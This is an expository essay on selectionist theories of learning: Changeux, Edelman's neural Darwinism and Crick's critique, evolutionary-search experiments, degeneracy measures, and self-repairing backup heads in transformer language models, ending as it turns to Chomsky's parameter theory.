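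Pruning during childhood can't explain how an adult learns a new fact in seconds. In the 1983 book *Neuronal Man*, Changeux extended the theory to faster learning by treating patterns of activity, instead of synapses, as the variants. Groups of neurons fire together spontaneously in many combinations, which he called pre-representations. Most of these fade immediately. If one matches, or "resonates" with, the activity that a sensory input produces, the brain stabilizes it and stores it as a representation of something in the world.

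Dehaene, Changeux and Nadal (1987) turned selective stabilization into a working model of how a young swamp sparrow might learn its song. Their network has clusters of neurons that inhibit one another, and groups of three neurons that briefly alter the strength of a connection. Without input, it produces somewhat random sequences of notes. Hearing a song biases these sequences, and a learning rule stabilizes the ones that result. The network can only learn sequences that it could already produce on its own.

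Changeux and Dehaene later replaced resonance with reward. In these models, a "generator of diversity" activates one pattern after another, success stabilizes the current pattern, and failure restarts the search. Simulated organisms of this kind passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out a hidden sorting rule when told only whether each choice is "right" or "wrong".

Fernando and colleagues doubt that this could scale up to something like language. Changeux suggested that the brain recombines parts of earlier patterns to create new hypotheses, but did not explain how a useful feature of one group of neurons would carry over to the combination. Without such a mechanism, the search amounts to a random walk biased by reward. That can be enough for a card-sorting task with a few possible rules, but it is a slow way to search an enormous space.

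### Strengthening as replication

Francis Crick remarked that a "theory of synaptic selection" would describe almost all theories of neural nets, since nearly all of them strengthen some connections and weaken others. In 1998 Paul Adams tried to make the comparison with evolution more exact by matching the parts one by one:

| Evolution | Adams's counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|
| Replication | Lasting strengthening of a synapse |
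| Death | Lasting weakening of a synapse |
| Genotype | The set of inputs to a neuron |
| Development of traits from genes | The way inputs determine outputs |
| Survival of the fittest | A modified form of Hebb's rule |

Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Synapses release their chemical signal in packets. Adams considers a synapse to have replicated when it goes from releasing one packet to two.

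Fernando and colleagues object that in evolution the two copies normally separate and can then have their own histories, while two packets at one synapse remain part of the same connection. They also find it unclear what corresponds to an organism. But in Adams's scheme, a synapse can also produce a new contact that may join a different pair of cells. This would be replication with mutation, and Fernando and colleagues accept that it could in principle support truly Darwinian evolution.

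### Oja's rule and Eigen's equation

A plain Hebbian rule has the drawback that strong synapses can keep growing without limit. Erkki Oja's version prevents this. If x_i is the activity of input i, w_i is the strength of its synapse, and y is the neuron's output, the rule is:

change in w_i = η × y × (x_i − y × w_i)

As before, η is the learning rate. The output y is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its synaptic strength. Writing out that sum in the first part of the rule gives:

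change in w_i = η × (x_i² × w_i + Σ x_i × x_j × w_j − y² × w_i)

The sum covers every synapse j other than i. Manfred Eigen's equation for a population of replicating molecules, such as RNA, has nearly the same form:

rate of change of n_i = A_i × Q_i × n_i + Σ m_ij × n_j − φ × n_i

Here n_i is the amount of sequence i, A_i is its replication rate, and Q_i is the fraction of its copies that are accurate. The second term adds the copies of sequence i that other sequences produce by mutation, at rates m_ij. The last term removes molecules to keep the total constant. Oja's corresponding term keeps the sum of the squared strengths near 1.

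The match requires a very odd kind of mutation. Suppose two synapses have strengths 0.6 and 0.8 and both inputs have activity 1, so that y = 1.4. For the weaker synapse, the "copying" term is 0.6, the "mutation" term is 0.8 and the loss is 1.96 × 0.6 = 1.176. With a learning rate of 0.1, its strength rises by 0.0224. The rates of "mutation" and "replication" are equal, and "mutation" contributes more to the synapse's growth than its own "replication" does. In molecular populations, mutation rates are typically orders of magnitude lower, and molecules that turned into other kinds as readily as they produced their own would hardly have heredity.

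In the neuron, the "mutation" terms strengthen a synapse when its input is active at the same time as other inputs. This allows the neuron to detect correlations, a function that has little to do with mutation. Fernando and colleagues add that Eigen's equation can reproduce Oja's rule with the right rates, but Oja's rule cannot reproduce ordinary molecular evolution in general. Oja's rule also never adds a synapse to the original list. So the shared mathematics does not make synapses units of evolution.

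### Seung's hedonistic synapse

Sebastian Seung's 2003 model starts from the fact that synapses are unreliable. When a signal arrives, a synapse sometimes releases its chemical transmitter and sometimes fails to. Seung proposed that each synapse adjusts its probability of release according to what follows:

- If reward follows a release, release becomes more likely. If reward follows a failure, release becomes less likely.
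- Punishment has the opposite effect in each case.

Seung compared the randomness of neurotransmitter release to genetic mutation. He also called the process stochastic gradient ascent, meaning that the synapses' settings change randomly but tend to move in the direction that increases average reward.

A simplified version with one synapse shows why. Let q be a setting that controls the probability of release, p, through the standard S-shaped curve p = 1 / (1 + e^−q). After each signal, q changes by:

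η × R × (r − p)

R is the reward, and r is 1 after a release and 0 after a failure. Suppose that p is 0.2 and that a release brings a reward of 1 and a failure brings none. A release then raises q by 0.8η, and a failure leaves q unchanged. Releases happen one time in five, so the average change is 0.16η. The average reward is p, and the slope of p with respect to q is p × (1 − p), which is also 0.16. The average step is therefore the learning rate times the slope of the reward, as in gradient ascent. The same holds when many synapses receive one shared reward signal, although the individual steps are much noisier.

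This synapse produces two random variants, release and failure, and their consequences make one or the other more common, which is selection in Price's sense. Over many trials, the same adjustments also follow the gradient of the average reward. Fernando and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the synapse is not Darwinian, because nothing in it copies itself. Unlike backpropagation, the synapse needs random trials to find the gradient.

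## Neural Darwinism and selection among groups of neurons

Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain learns by selecting among groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Edelman had shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on antibodies, and *Darwin's neuroscientist* (Seth, 2014) describes the theory as applying the same principles of variation and selection to the brain. Edelman first published the theory of neuronal group selection in 1978 and set it out at length in the 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*.

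Edelman (1993) gives two observations behind the theory in *Neural Darwinism*, a review article that shares the book's title. Brains within a species differ far more than an engineer could tolerate in machines built to the same design, yet the animals still behave in ways characteristic of their species. Also, the world isn't divided into objects and events in advance, so a newborn animal must inherit or develop its own way of dividing it. Edelman thought both observations counted against treating the brain as a computer that follows instructions. In a selectionist theory, the differences between neural circuits are the variation that selection needs.

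### How neuronal group selection works

The theory has three mechanisms, and a further component, the value system, guides them:

1. **Developmental selection** produces the primary repertoire. As in Changeux's theory, genes do not specify every connection. Cells divide, migrate, stick to one another, extend branches and die, and neural activity influences some of these events. Each brain region ends up with many groups that differ in their local wiring, although its overall layout is similar from one individual to the next.
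2. **Experiential selection** produces the secondary repertoire. As the animal behaves, some synapses grow stronger and others weaker, mostly without major changes in anatomy. When a similar signal arrives later, the groups and circuits that experience has strengthened are more likely to respond.
3. **Reentrant signaling** coordinates groups in different maps. A map is a region whose neurons correspond in an orderly way to a sensory surface such as the retina or skin. Maps exchange signals continuously, in both directions, along many parallel connections. If an object activates one group in a map for color and another in a map for movement, the connections between the two groups tend to strengthen, which links the responses.
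4. **Value systems** bias what experience strengthens. These are inherited structures that respond to certain outcomes, such as a pleasant taste, and their signals promote changes in recently active synapses.

Edelman distinguished reentry from feedback, which corrects errors in a defined output. Reentry has no predefined output and no preferred direction. In computer models, it allowed groups of neurons that responded to different parts of one moving pattern to fire in synchrony, which separated that pattern from an overlapping one. The models did this without a master area to combine the groups' responses.

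In Edelman's theory, experiential selection works through what he called "differential amplification" of populations of synapses, rather than through differential reproduction as in natural selection. The theory predicts that neuronal groups exist and are the targets of selection, and he wrote that it should be discarded if that prediction failed.

There was some evidence for such groups. Gray and Singer showed cats a moving bar and found that neighboring neurons in the visual cortex fired in a coordinated rhythm of about 40 cycles per second while the bar was present. In monkeys, cutting a nerve or repeatedly stimulating the skin shifted the borders between the cortical areas that respond to different patches of skin. But the borders stayed sharp, no more than one or two cells wide, even though the incoming axons spread much farther. Edelman argued that competition between single neurons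 would have produced a "salt and pepper" pattern instead.

These findings suggest that neighboring neurons act together, but they don't establish that the groups existed before the experience that supposedly selected them. Experience could also have organized the neurons into groups.

### What the Darwin machines learned

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the theory could work by building simulated nervous systems, most of them named Darwin. Darwin III had one movable eye and an arm with four joints, and its simulated environment contained objects of different shapes that moved at random. A random number generator drove its initial neural activity. Before training, the arm moved in many directions.

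The programmers gave Darwin III a value system with rules such as "seeing is better than not seeing", but no instructions for following an object with its eye. When something strongly stimulated the center of the retina, the simulation strengthened the synapses that had been active shortly before. Movements that happened to bring an object into view therefore became more likely. Darwin III learned to track objects and to reach out and touch them. It also sorted 55 objects into two classes, responding to striped, bumpy ones by flailing its arm.

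No two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, but their behavior converged in the directions the value systems favored. When the researchers removed the value networks, the behavior did not converge. Selection in this model depended on a standard of success the designers supplied, even though they did not specify which movements would meet it. Edelman compared that standard to the values an animal inherits from evolution. He also acknowledged that the choice of networks and stimuli could have inadvertently biased the results, which was one reason for building later machines that moved in real rooms.

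One of these, described in Edelman's *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007), was Darwin VII, a wheeled device with a camera, microphones and a gripper. About 20,000 simulated neuronal units with 450,000 connections controlled it. It explored an area scattered with steel blocks. Striped blocks conducted electricity well, which the gripper registered as a good taste, while blocks with blobs conducted poorly and tasted bad. At first Darwin VII had to grip a block before it reacted. After about ten encounters it reacted to the pattern alone, and more than 90 percent of the time it gripped the striped blocks and backed away from the others.

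Darwin VII learned what the patterns meant from their consequences, and it could relearn them when the experimenters switched the tastes. This is good evidence that value signals and changing synapses are enough for such a task. It is weaker evidence for selection among groups, because other accounts of learning from reward predict the same behavior. In 2007 Eugene Izhikevich formulated neural Darwinism as a version of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in which dopamine controls how synapses change.

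### Selection or group formation

Patton and Parisi (1989), in *Brains, computation, and selection*, mentioned the book's lavish brochures and prominent advertisements and predicted that neuroscientists would find it hard to ignore. Its best-known critic was Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had also turned to neuroscience. The Scientist's *University Briefs* reported a talk in which Crick granted that the book contained "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas" but said that the claims made for it were misleading.

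In his 1989 review "Neural Edelmanism", Crick wrote that he could not find a worthwhile analogy between natural selection and brain development, and that Edelman had not presented one. He accepted that strengthening a connection might be compared to an immune cell multiplying, but this would be selection of synapses, not of groups of neurons.

Crick had a more specific objection to one of Edelman's simulations, which modeled the part of the cortex that responds to touch. The simulation began with a confused mass of connections and ended with fairly distinct groups. Crick thought this change was too extreme to count as selecting groups, though it might involve selecting synapses. He suggested calling it "group formation".

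The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod had reviewed the same book and found the analogy convincing. In Edelman's theory, groups differ in their connections and in the signals they are sensitive to, so they respond differently to a stimulus. Synaptic changes then alter how likely each group is to respond again. Michod saw these differences in response as the counterpart of differences in reproduction.

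Fernando and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the two meanings of selection. Michod's analogy holds in Price's sense. A group's pattern of connections is its trait, and its probability of becoming active is its amount. Experience can increase that amount without changing the trait. But groups are not units of evolution, because they do not multiply or pass their patterns of connections to one another. Fernando and colleagues conclude that the theory is selectionist but that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for it. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* also says the name may be a misnomer, because the process originally described has only one round of variation and selection.

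Edelman replied in 1993 that Crick and other critics misunderstood selection. But Crick's point about group formation does not depend on whether groups reproduce. Even in Price's sense, selection among groups requires their relative amounts to change, but much of the change in the simulation seems to have happened within the groups.

A small example shows how the level of description matters. Suppose two groups receive signals from a thumb and a finger, and experience doubles the strength of every thumb synapse while leaving the finger synapses alone:

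| | Thumb strength | Finger strength | Thumb's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A before | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Group A after | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Group B before | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Group B after | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

The thumb's share of all synaptic strength rises from 4/8 to 8/12, an increase of 1/6. Total strength grows by a factor of 1.5, so the left side of the Price equation is 1.5 × 1/6 = 0.25. If synapses are the variants, selection accounts for all of this change, since every synapse still carries signals from the same source. If groups are the variants, their fitnesses are 7/4 and 5/4, and the selection term is 0.0625, a quarter of the total. The remaining 0.1875 is the transmission term, because the mix of inputs within each group has changed.

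Fernando and colleagues concede that the relative size of these terms is a problem for Edelman, and offer two answers. The first is that selection can act on groups once they are stable, but this applies only after the groups have formed. The second is that evolutionary biologists have used the Price equation to study how new units form, for example when separate genes came together in the first cells. This brings group formation within evolutionary theory, but doesn't make it selection among existing groups. As of 2012, nobody had applied the Price equation to simulations of synapses and groups to measure how much selection occurred at each level.

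Seth thinks Crick's criticism has less force now that neuroscientists focus more on the activity of whole populations of neurons. That trend supports Edelman's interest in populations, but it does not show whether experience selects among them.

### Learning without copies

In 1997 Van Belle argued that the lack of replication was more than a problem of terminology. When an organism reproduces, a mutant offspring can fail without destroying the parent, but when a neuronal group changes for the worse, its earlier form is lost. Van Belle demonstrated the problem with a variant of an early simulation called Darwin I. He maintained that the process amounted to random search and wasn't even hill-climbing, because a hill-climber returns to its previous position after an unsuccessful step.

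Fernando and colleagues reply that this goes too far. Seung's hedonistic synapse and some other methods improve without any record of their earlier settings. Learning without replication therefore need not be random, though it might be less powerful.

To compare the possibilities, they classify search methods according to whether candidate solutions compete and whether they pass information to one another. They return to the analogy of robots looking for the highest point in a mountainous landscape:

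| Kind of search | What the robots do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary | One robot tries nearby positions | Hill-climbing, simulated annealing |
| Parallel | Many robots search independently | Independent hill-climbers |
| Parallel with competition | Higher robots get more chances to explore | Reinforcement learning, Changeux's synaptic selection, Edelman's neural Darwinism |
| Parallel with competition and copying | Higher robots also recruit others to their positions | Natural selection, the adaptive immune system, genetic algorithms |

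Simulated annealing is a form of hill-climbing that sometimes accepts a worse position, but does so less often as the search proceeds. Genetic algorithms are computer programs that mutate and copy candidate solutions.

Robots that search independently waste effort, because one that gets stuck on a minor peak is of no further use. Competition shifts effort toward the more promising robots, but the others stay where they are. With copying, the whole population can move to the best position found so far and continue from there. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places neural Darwinism halfway between hill-climbing and a full evolutionary search, and *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* describes Edelman's and Changeux's models as hill-climbing algorithms.

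The classification covers only methods that generate candidates and test them, so it has no place for gradient descent by backpropagation.

### The robot experiment

Fernando and colleagues then tested how much copying helps. They searched for a network to control a robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle, using a camera under very variable lighting. They ran the search in a simulation that earlier work had checked against the real robot. Each method could change the number of units in the network, their connections, and which points of the camera image they received. Successful networks typically had 200 to 300 adjustable values.

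Each candidate network had 16 trials, and the scoring gave the most weight to its worst results. A network that covered half the distance to the triangle every time would score 0.5, while one that succeeded completely in half the trials and made no progress in the others would score about 0.26. The maximum score was 1, and randomly generated networks averaged about 0.02.

Every method used the same kinds of mutation and had a total of 8 million evaluations, spread over many runs. None combined parts of two parents. The final scores were:

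| Method | Copying between candidates | Mean | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed evolutionary algorithm | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple evolutionary algorithm | Yes | 0.821 | 0.666–1.00 |
| Competing hill-climbers | No | 0.382 | 0.281–0.512 |
| Restarted hill-climbers, four versions | No | 0.133–0.149 | 0.028–0.291 |
| Restarted hill-climber, fifth version | No | 0.033 | 0.003–0.087 |

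The most useful comparison is between the distributed evolutionary algorithm and the competing hill-climbers. Both had a population of 100 candidates on a grid and gave the better ones more chances to produce mutants. In the evolutionary algorithm, a mutant could replace a neighbor, so good designs spread across the grid, whereas a hill-climber's mutant could replace only its own parent, and only if it scored higher. The hill-climbers quickly reached moderate scores and then stalled, while the evolutionary algorithm found a perfect solution in all 85 runs. Letting the hill-climbers accept equal or occasionally worse mutants made no significant difference.

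Copying therefore helped a lot on this problem, but other things mattered too. The simple evolutionary algorithm also copied its candidates, but it found perfect solutions in only 55 percent of runs. It replaced almost the whole population at once instead of letting designs spread between neighbors.

Fernando and colleagues chose a difficult task, with noisy scores and a few widely separated regions of good solutions, so their result does not show that copying always helps. Restarted hill-climbers can do as well or better when a landscape has many smooth peaks that are easy to reach. In 1994 Mitchell, Holland and Forrest surprised specialists by showing that a hill-climber could beat a genetic algorithm on a problem designed to suit genetic algorithms.

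The experiment also did not test Edelman's theory directly. The competing hill-climbers belong to the same class as neural Darwinism, but Fernando and colleagues note that Edelman's models also use Hebbian learning, whose changes are not random. They did not test any gradient-based method, so the experiment gives no basis for ranking gradient descent below evolutionary search.

### The neuronal replicator hypothesis

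If copying is so useful, the brain might have a way to do it. The neuronal replicator hypothesis proposes that the brain contains real units of evolution above the level of the synapse. Neurons hardly ever divide, so these units would have to be patterns that one set of neurons reproduces in another, such as arrangements of connections or states of activity.

One model copies connections by making one layer of neurons infer the wiring of another. It relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a form of learning that strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. Copying takes place in three steps:

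1. Random stimulation makes neurons in the parent layer fire, and the activity spreads along that layer's connections.
2. Parallel fibers carry the activity of each parent neuron to a corresponding neuron in the offspring layer, whose internal connections are still weak.
3. If one parent neuron regularly makes another fire, their counterparts also fire in that order. The connection between the counterparts grows stronger, so the offspring layer comes to resemble the parent.

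The inference can go wrong because different wiring can produce similar activity. If neuron 1 excites neuron 2, which excites neuron 3, then neuron 3 tends to fire after neuron 1 even without a direct connection between them. The offspring layer may add that connection by mistake. Early versions of the model used extra neurons to correct such errors, and could evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons toward a chosen pattern. In a later version without these extra neurons, an offspring neuron has a 1.4 percent chance of firing when the parent's signal arrives alone, but at least a 15 percent chance when a signal from within its own layer arrives at the same moment.

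Other models copy patterns of activity. William Calvin suggested that patterns of firing spread across the cortex in hexagonal arrays, but Fernando and colleagues found no evidence for the ring of activation around each cell that this would require. They proposed a simpler mechanism, in which neurons that can stay in either of two states allow a pattern to pass from one set of neurons to another, element by element. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* distinguishes this piecemeal copying from holistic copying, in which a network reproduces a whole stored memory at once. Copying activity could be much faster than copying wiring when the wiring requires new synapses, which take hours or days to grow.

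The evidence that real brains do any of this is thin. In work by Young and colleagues, one neuron acquired another's response characteristics, which Fernando and colleagues regard as a minimal case of copying. Other experiments found that stimulation can impose patterns on networks of cultured neurons, and that the firing patterns of cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, can induce lasting changes in synapses. These findings support some ingredients of the models, but they do not show a circuit producing a copy that then produces further copies, or selection among such copies.

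In 2012 Fernando and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether the brain contains units of evolution. They accepted that perhaps nothing above the level of the synapse evolves in the Darwinian sense. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, a 2015 paper that supports the idea, also concedes that experiments had not shown that neuronal copying occurs.

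## Degeneracy and redundancy as evidence of selection

Selection among circuits is hard to observe directly, so a recognizable trace of it would help. Edelman's work suggests degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job. (In Changeux's model, "degenerate" has an unrelated meaning and refers to withered synapses.) Strictly, redundancy means that identical parts do the same job. A spare tire is redundant because it is just like the other four. A car and a bus are degenerate as ways of getting to work because they are built differently and each can also do things the other can't. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) point out in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* that some biologists use the two words interchangeably.

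The genetic code is degenerate. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 61 of the 64 possible triplets specify 20 amino acids. Six triplets specify leucine, for example. Antibodies are degenerate too, because lymphocytes with different receptors can bind the same antigen.

### Why selection needs degeneracy

In a selectionist theory, the repertoire arises before there is any information about what it will have to recognize. Edelman reasoned that such a repertoire would have many gaps if only one variant could respond to each thing. If every variant responded to everything, the system couldn't tell things apart. The repertoire must therefore contain several variants that respond to the same thing, some better than others.

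A random repertoire that covers its inputs reliably will usually hold several matches for each. Suppose a random variant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching a given input. A repertoire of 100,000 variants contains one match on average, but has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Reducing that risk to 1 percent takes about 460,000 variants, which contain 4.6 matches on average. The matches also need to differ, because selection cannot favor one over another if they are identical.

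In a 2001 article, Edelman and Joseph Gally claimed that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. They gave examples at many levels of biology, from the genetic code to communication between animals, and discussed mice that develop almost normally after researchers disable a gene that had seemed important. Engineers design identical spares into their machines, whereas organisms evolve without a designer. Natural selection preserves whatever works, however it is built, so different structures that do the same job can persist together.

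This explains why selection tolerates degeneracy, but it explains less well why selection must produce it. A backup that an organism rarely needs can also decay, because mutations that damage it do little harm. Even if Edelman and Gally were right on both points, degeneracy would be evidence of selection only if other processes, such as instruction, produced it less often.

### Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

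Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of both properties in 1999, based on information theory. Their measures use mutual information, which is the number of bits that the state of some parts reveals about a system's output:

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

A is a set of parts and O is the output. H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits, and H(A, O) is the entropy of the two together. Mutual information doesn't show which of the two affects the other, so the experimenter injects random noise into the chosen parts and measures how much of it shows up in the output. For a system X with n parts, the two measures are:

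redundancy = Σ MI(x_j; O) − MI(X; O)

degeneracy = Σ [ average MI(S_k; O) − (k/n) × MI(X; O) ]

In the first formula, x_j is a single part and the sum covers all n parts. Redundancy is positive when the parts, tested one at a time, have more total effect on the output than they have together. In the second formula, S_k is a group of k parts, the average covers all groups of that size, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. If the parts' effects didn't overlap, an average group of k parts would account for k/n of the whole system's effect. Degeneracy is the sum, over all group sizes, of how far the average group's effect exceeds that share.

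Three switches that control some lights are enough to show how the measures differ. Flipping a switch changes the state of every light connected to it, and the "noise" is random flipping of the switches.

| Wiring | One switch | Two switches, average | All three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch has its own light | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A and B share light 1, C has light 2 | 1 bit | 5/3 bits | 2 bits | 1 | 2/3 |
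| A has light 1, B has light 2, C has both | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |
| All three share one light | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |

The second and third systems have the same redundancy. In the second, switch B duplicates A, and the two together can't control light 2. In the third, no two switches do the same thing, but any two can produce every combination of lights, so its degeneracy is higher. This comparison would be impossible with only two parts, because degeneracy would always equal half the redundancy.

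The degeneracy score can't be used alone, because the fourth system, with three identical switches, also scores 1. Only its higher redundancy distinguishes it from the system with three different switches.

In *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) applied the measure to simulated networks of ten on-off nodes and found another problem. In deterministic networks, cutting connections raised the score. They attribute this to isolated nodes whose output never changes, which the measure can't distinguish from nodes whose output is robust. When every node had a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as one would expect.

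The measure is also impractical for large systems. A network of 100 on-off nodes has about 10^30 possible states, far too many to sample. Researchers who study large artificial networks therefore usually remove a part and see whether other parts compensate.

### Backup parts within one network

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position, and a block of neurons called an MLP. The model gives a score, called a logit, to every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers remove, or "ablate", a part by replacing its output, often with the output it produced on unrelated text.

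In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to". They found "name mover" attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they removed these heads, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend too much on any one of them.

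In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout. They removed each layer's output in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout might still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

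Compensation doesn't always mean that another part has taken over the job. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. The compensation, which they call self-repair, was incomplete and varied a lot from one word to the next. They identified two causes that involve no substitute:

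- **Normalization.** The model rescales its internal signal before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. This made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers.
- **Reduced suppression.** Some neurons partly cancel the effect of earlier parts. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head there is no subtraction either, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

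According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally suppress names account for 39 percent of the self-repair after three name movers are removed. The backup heads repair the output by a different mechanism. They are the best example of degeneracy here, because Rushing and Nanda found that they sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. They are in later layers than the usual name movers, so different parts of one network can evidently do the same job.

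*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether such backups are specific to the part they replace. It ranks heads by how much more important they become after the removal of a known circuit of three heads. The documented backups ranked near the top. Each had about a 94 percent chance, on average, of outranking a randomly chosen other head, or 98 percent when the researchers kept the normalization fixed. The researchers also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 at a similar depth whose removal did the most similar damage. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups.

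This rules out the possibility that the backups respond to damage of any kind, or that normalization creates them. But it describes a finished network and doesn't explain how the backups came to be there. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) observes that research on self-repair has mostly located the compensating parts after deletion.

### Different solutions from different starting points

Degeneracy can also occur between networks, when training runs that start from different random weights reach different solutions to the same task. This resembles Changeux's variability theorem, according to which different wiring in different animals can produce the same behavior. Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step and so can retain information about earlier inputs. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent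 neural networks* (2021) reported that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this systematically in 3,400 networks. Their four tasks included comparing two pulses separated by a delay and tracking a position from information about speed and direction. For each task they trained 50 networks of 128 units from different random weights, and stopped when each reached a similar error. They then compared the networks in three ways:

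- **Behavior:** how much the networks' errors varied on longer trials or delays than they had met in training.
- **Dynamics:** how differently their activity developed over time.
- **Weights:** how different their connections were, after matching up the units as closely as possible.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. So networks can solve a problem in roughly the same way using different connections. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures, the opposite of what one would expect if spare capacity led to more varied solutions.

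*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed different internal structures, although one feature largely persisted across runs. It calls this degeneracy and cites Edelman and Gally. The networks learned by supervised training, in which the error on each example guides changes to the network.

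Ordinary training also finds only some of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalizes a new network if its activity is too easy to predict from the activity of earlier networks. The resulting networks kept information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of the stable states that networks usually settle into. Some did better than ordinarily trained networks on difficult tests that differed from their training.

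### Degeneracy without selection

Counting trained networks as further examples of selection producing degeneracy assumes that gradient descent is selection, which is the question degeneracy was supposed to help settle. A better test is whether a clearly instructive process can also produce degeneracy.

Degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function, can arise without selection from a set of existing variants. A locksmith can make a key by impressioning, which means filing a blank where the lock's pins leave marks. Two locksmiths who do this for the same lock may produce keys that differ wherever the pins don't touch the metal. Both keys open the lock, though neither locksmith chose from a set of finished keys.

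The same thing happens in a very small neural network. The one-weight network described earlier had only one solution, a weight of 3. If the signal passes through two weights in succession, any pair whose product is 3 works. Gradient descent with very small steps takes the starting pair (1, 1) to about (1.73, 1.73), and takes (2, 0) to about (2.37, 1.27). The two networks end up with different weights but the same behavior. Neither run contains a population of candidates, and each starting point leads to one predictable result.

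Adding the second weight replaced a single solution with a curve of them. Larger networks have many more equivalent solutions. Renumbering the 128 units in one of Huang and colleagues' networks gives more than 10^215 arrangements with the same behavior, so the researchers matched up the units before comparing weights. Extra parameters therefore allow degeneracy, but their results show that the number of parameters doesn't determine how much degeneracy training produces.

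In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) give a clear case in which degeneracy comes from the task itself. Their network receives a brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay. The task specifies the output only at that moment, so a vast range of solutions is possible, and Qian and Pehlevan describe gradient descent as only a "tiebreaker" among them. Starting from small weights, gradient descent finds a solution in which one pattern of activity persists through the delay. If the researchers instead minimize the network's total activity, the best solutions pass the signal through a long chain of patterns that amplify it just before the network has to respond.

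Backups within one network can also have other causes. Dropout favors them directly, since a network makes a smaller error if it has a substitute for a missing part. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would have a similar effect, but they call this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads may be able to do the same task, and that the earliest one to detect that the task is needed performs it and produces a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, the task is still needed and a later head performs it. None of these explanations requires training to have sorted among heads that already had the ability.

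### A more discriminating test

Better evidence of selection would be alternatives that exist before training and that training retains at different rates. A researcher could measure what each unit or small group of units responds to while the weights are still random, then use those responses to predict which ones will become important. Selection implies that the useful ones gain influence while roughly keeping their initial responses. If the gradient shapes whichever units are available, their initial responses should predict much less.

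Showing that the starting weights affect the result would not be enough to establish selection. The two-weight network had no alternatives to select from, yet its starting weights completely determined the result.

A stronger test would be to remove the promising units before training, as Ada and Byrt removed the immune cells that matched an antigen. If learning then fails, or takes much longer than it does after removing the same number of other units, the network was relying on what the promising units could already do. The researcher would have to remove all the matching units, because in a degenerate repertoire another match can replace a missing one. Ada and Byrt used a radioactive protein to find every cell that bound it, but nobody has an equally simple way to find every useful combination of units in a random network.

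Neither kind of study of degeneracy provides this evidence, because the self-repair experiments removed parts from networks that were already trained, and Huang and colleagues compared their networks only after training. An adequate experiment would also have to track how much the surviving units changed. If those units acquired most of their useful responses as they gained influence, most of the improvement would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, even if the researcher had correctly predicted which units would survive.

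## Language acquisition as the setting of parameters

Experiments on brains and neural networks rarely show which alternatives existed before learning began. Around 1980, Noam Chomsky developed a theory of language that specifies them. According to this theory, children inherit principles common to all human languages and a limited number of parameters, each with a few possible values. Setting every parameter gives one grammar, the system a speaker uses to form and understand sentences.

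One parameter determines whether verbs come before or after their objects. English speakers say "eat apples", while Japanese speakers use the order "apples eat". A child who has inherited this parameter only needs to find out which order the people around them use.

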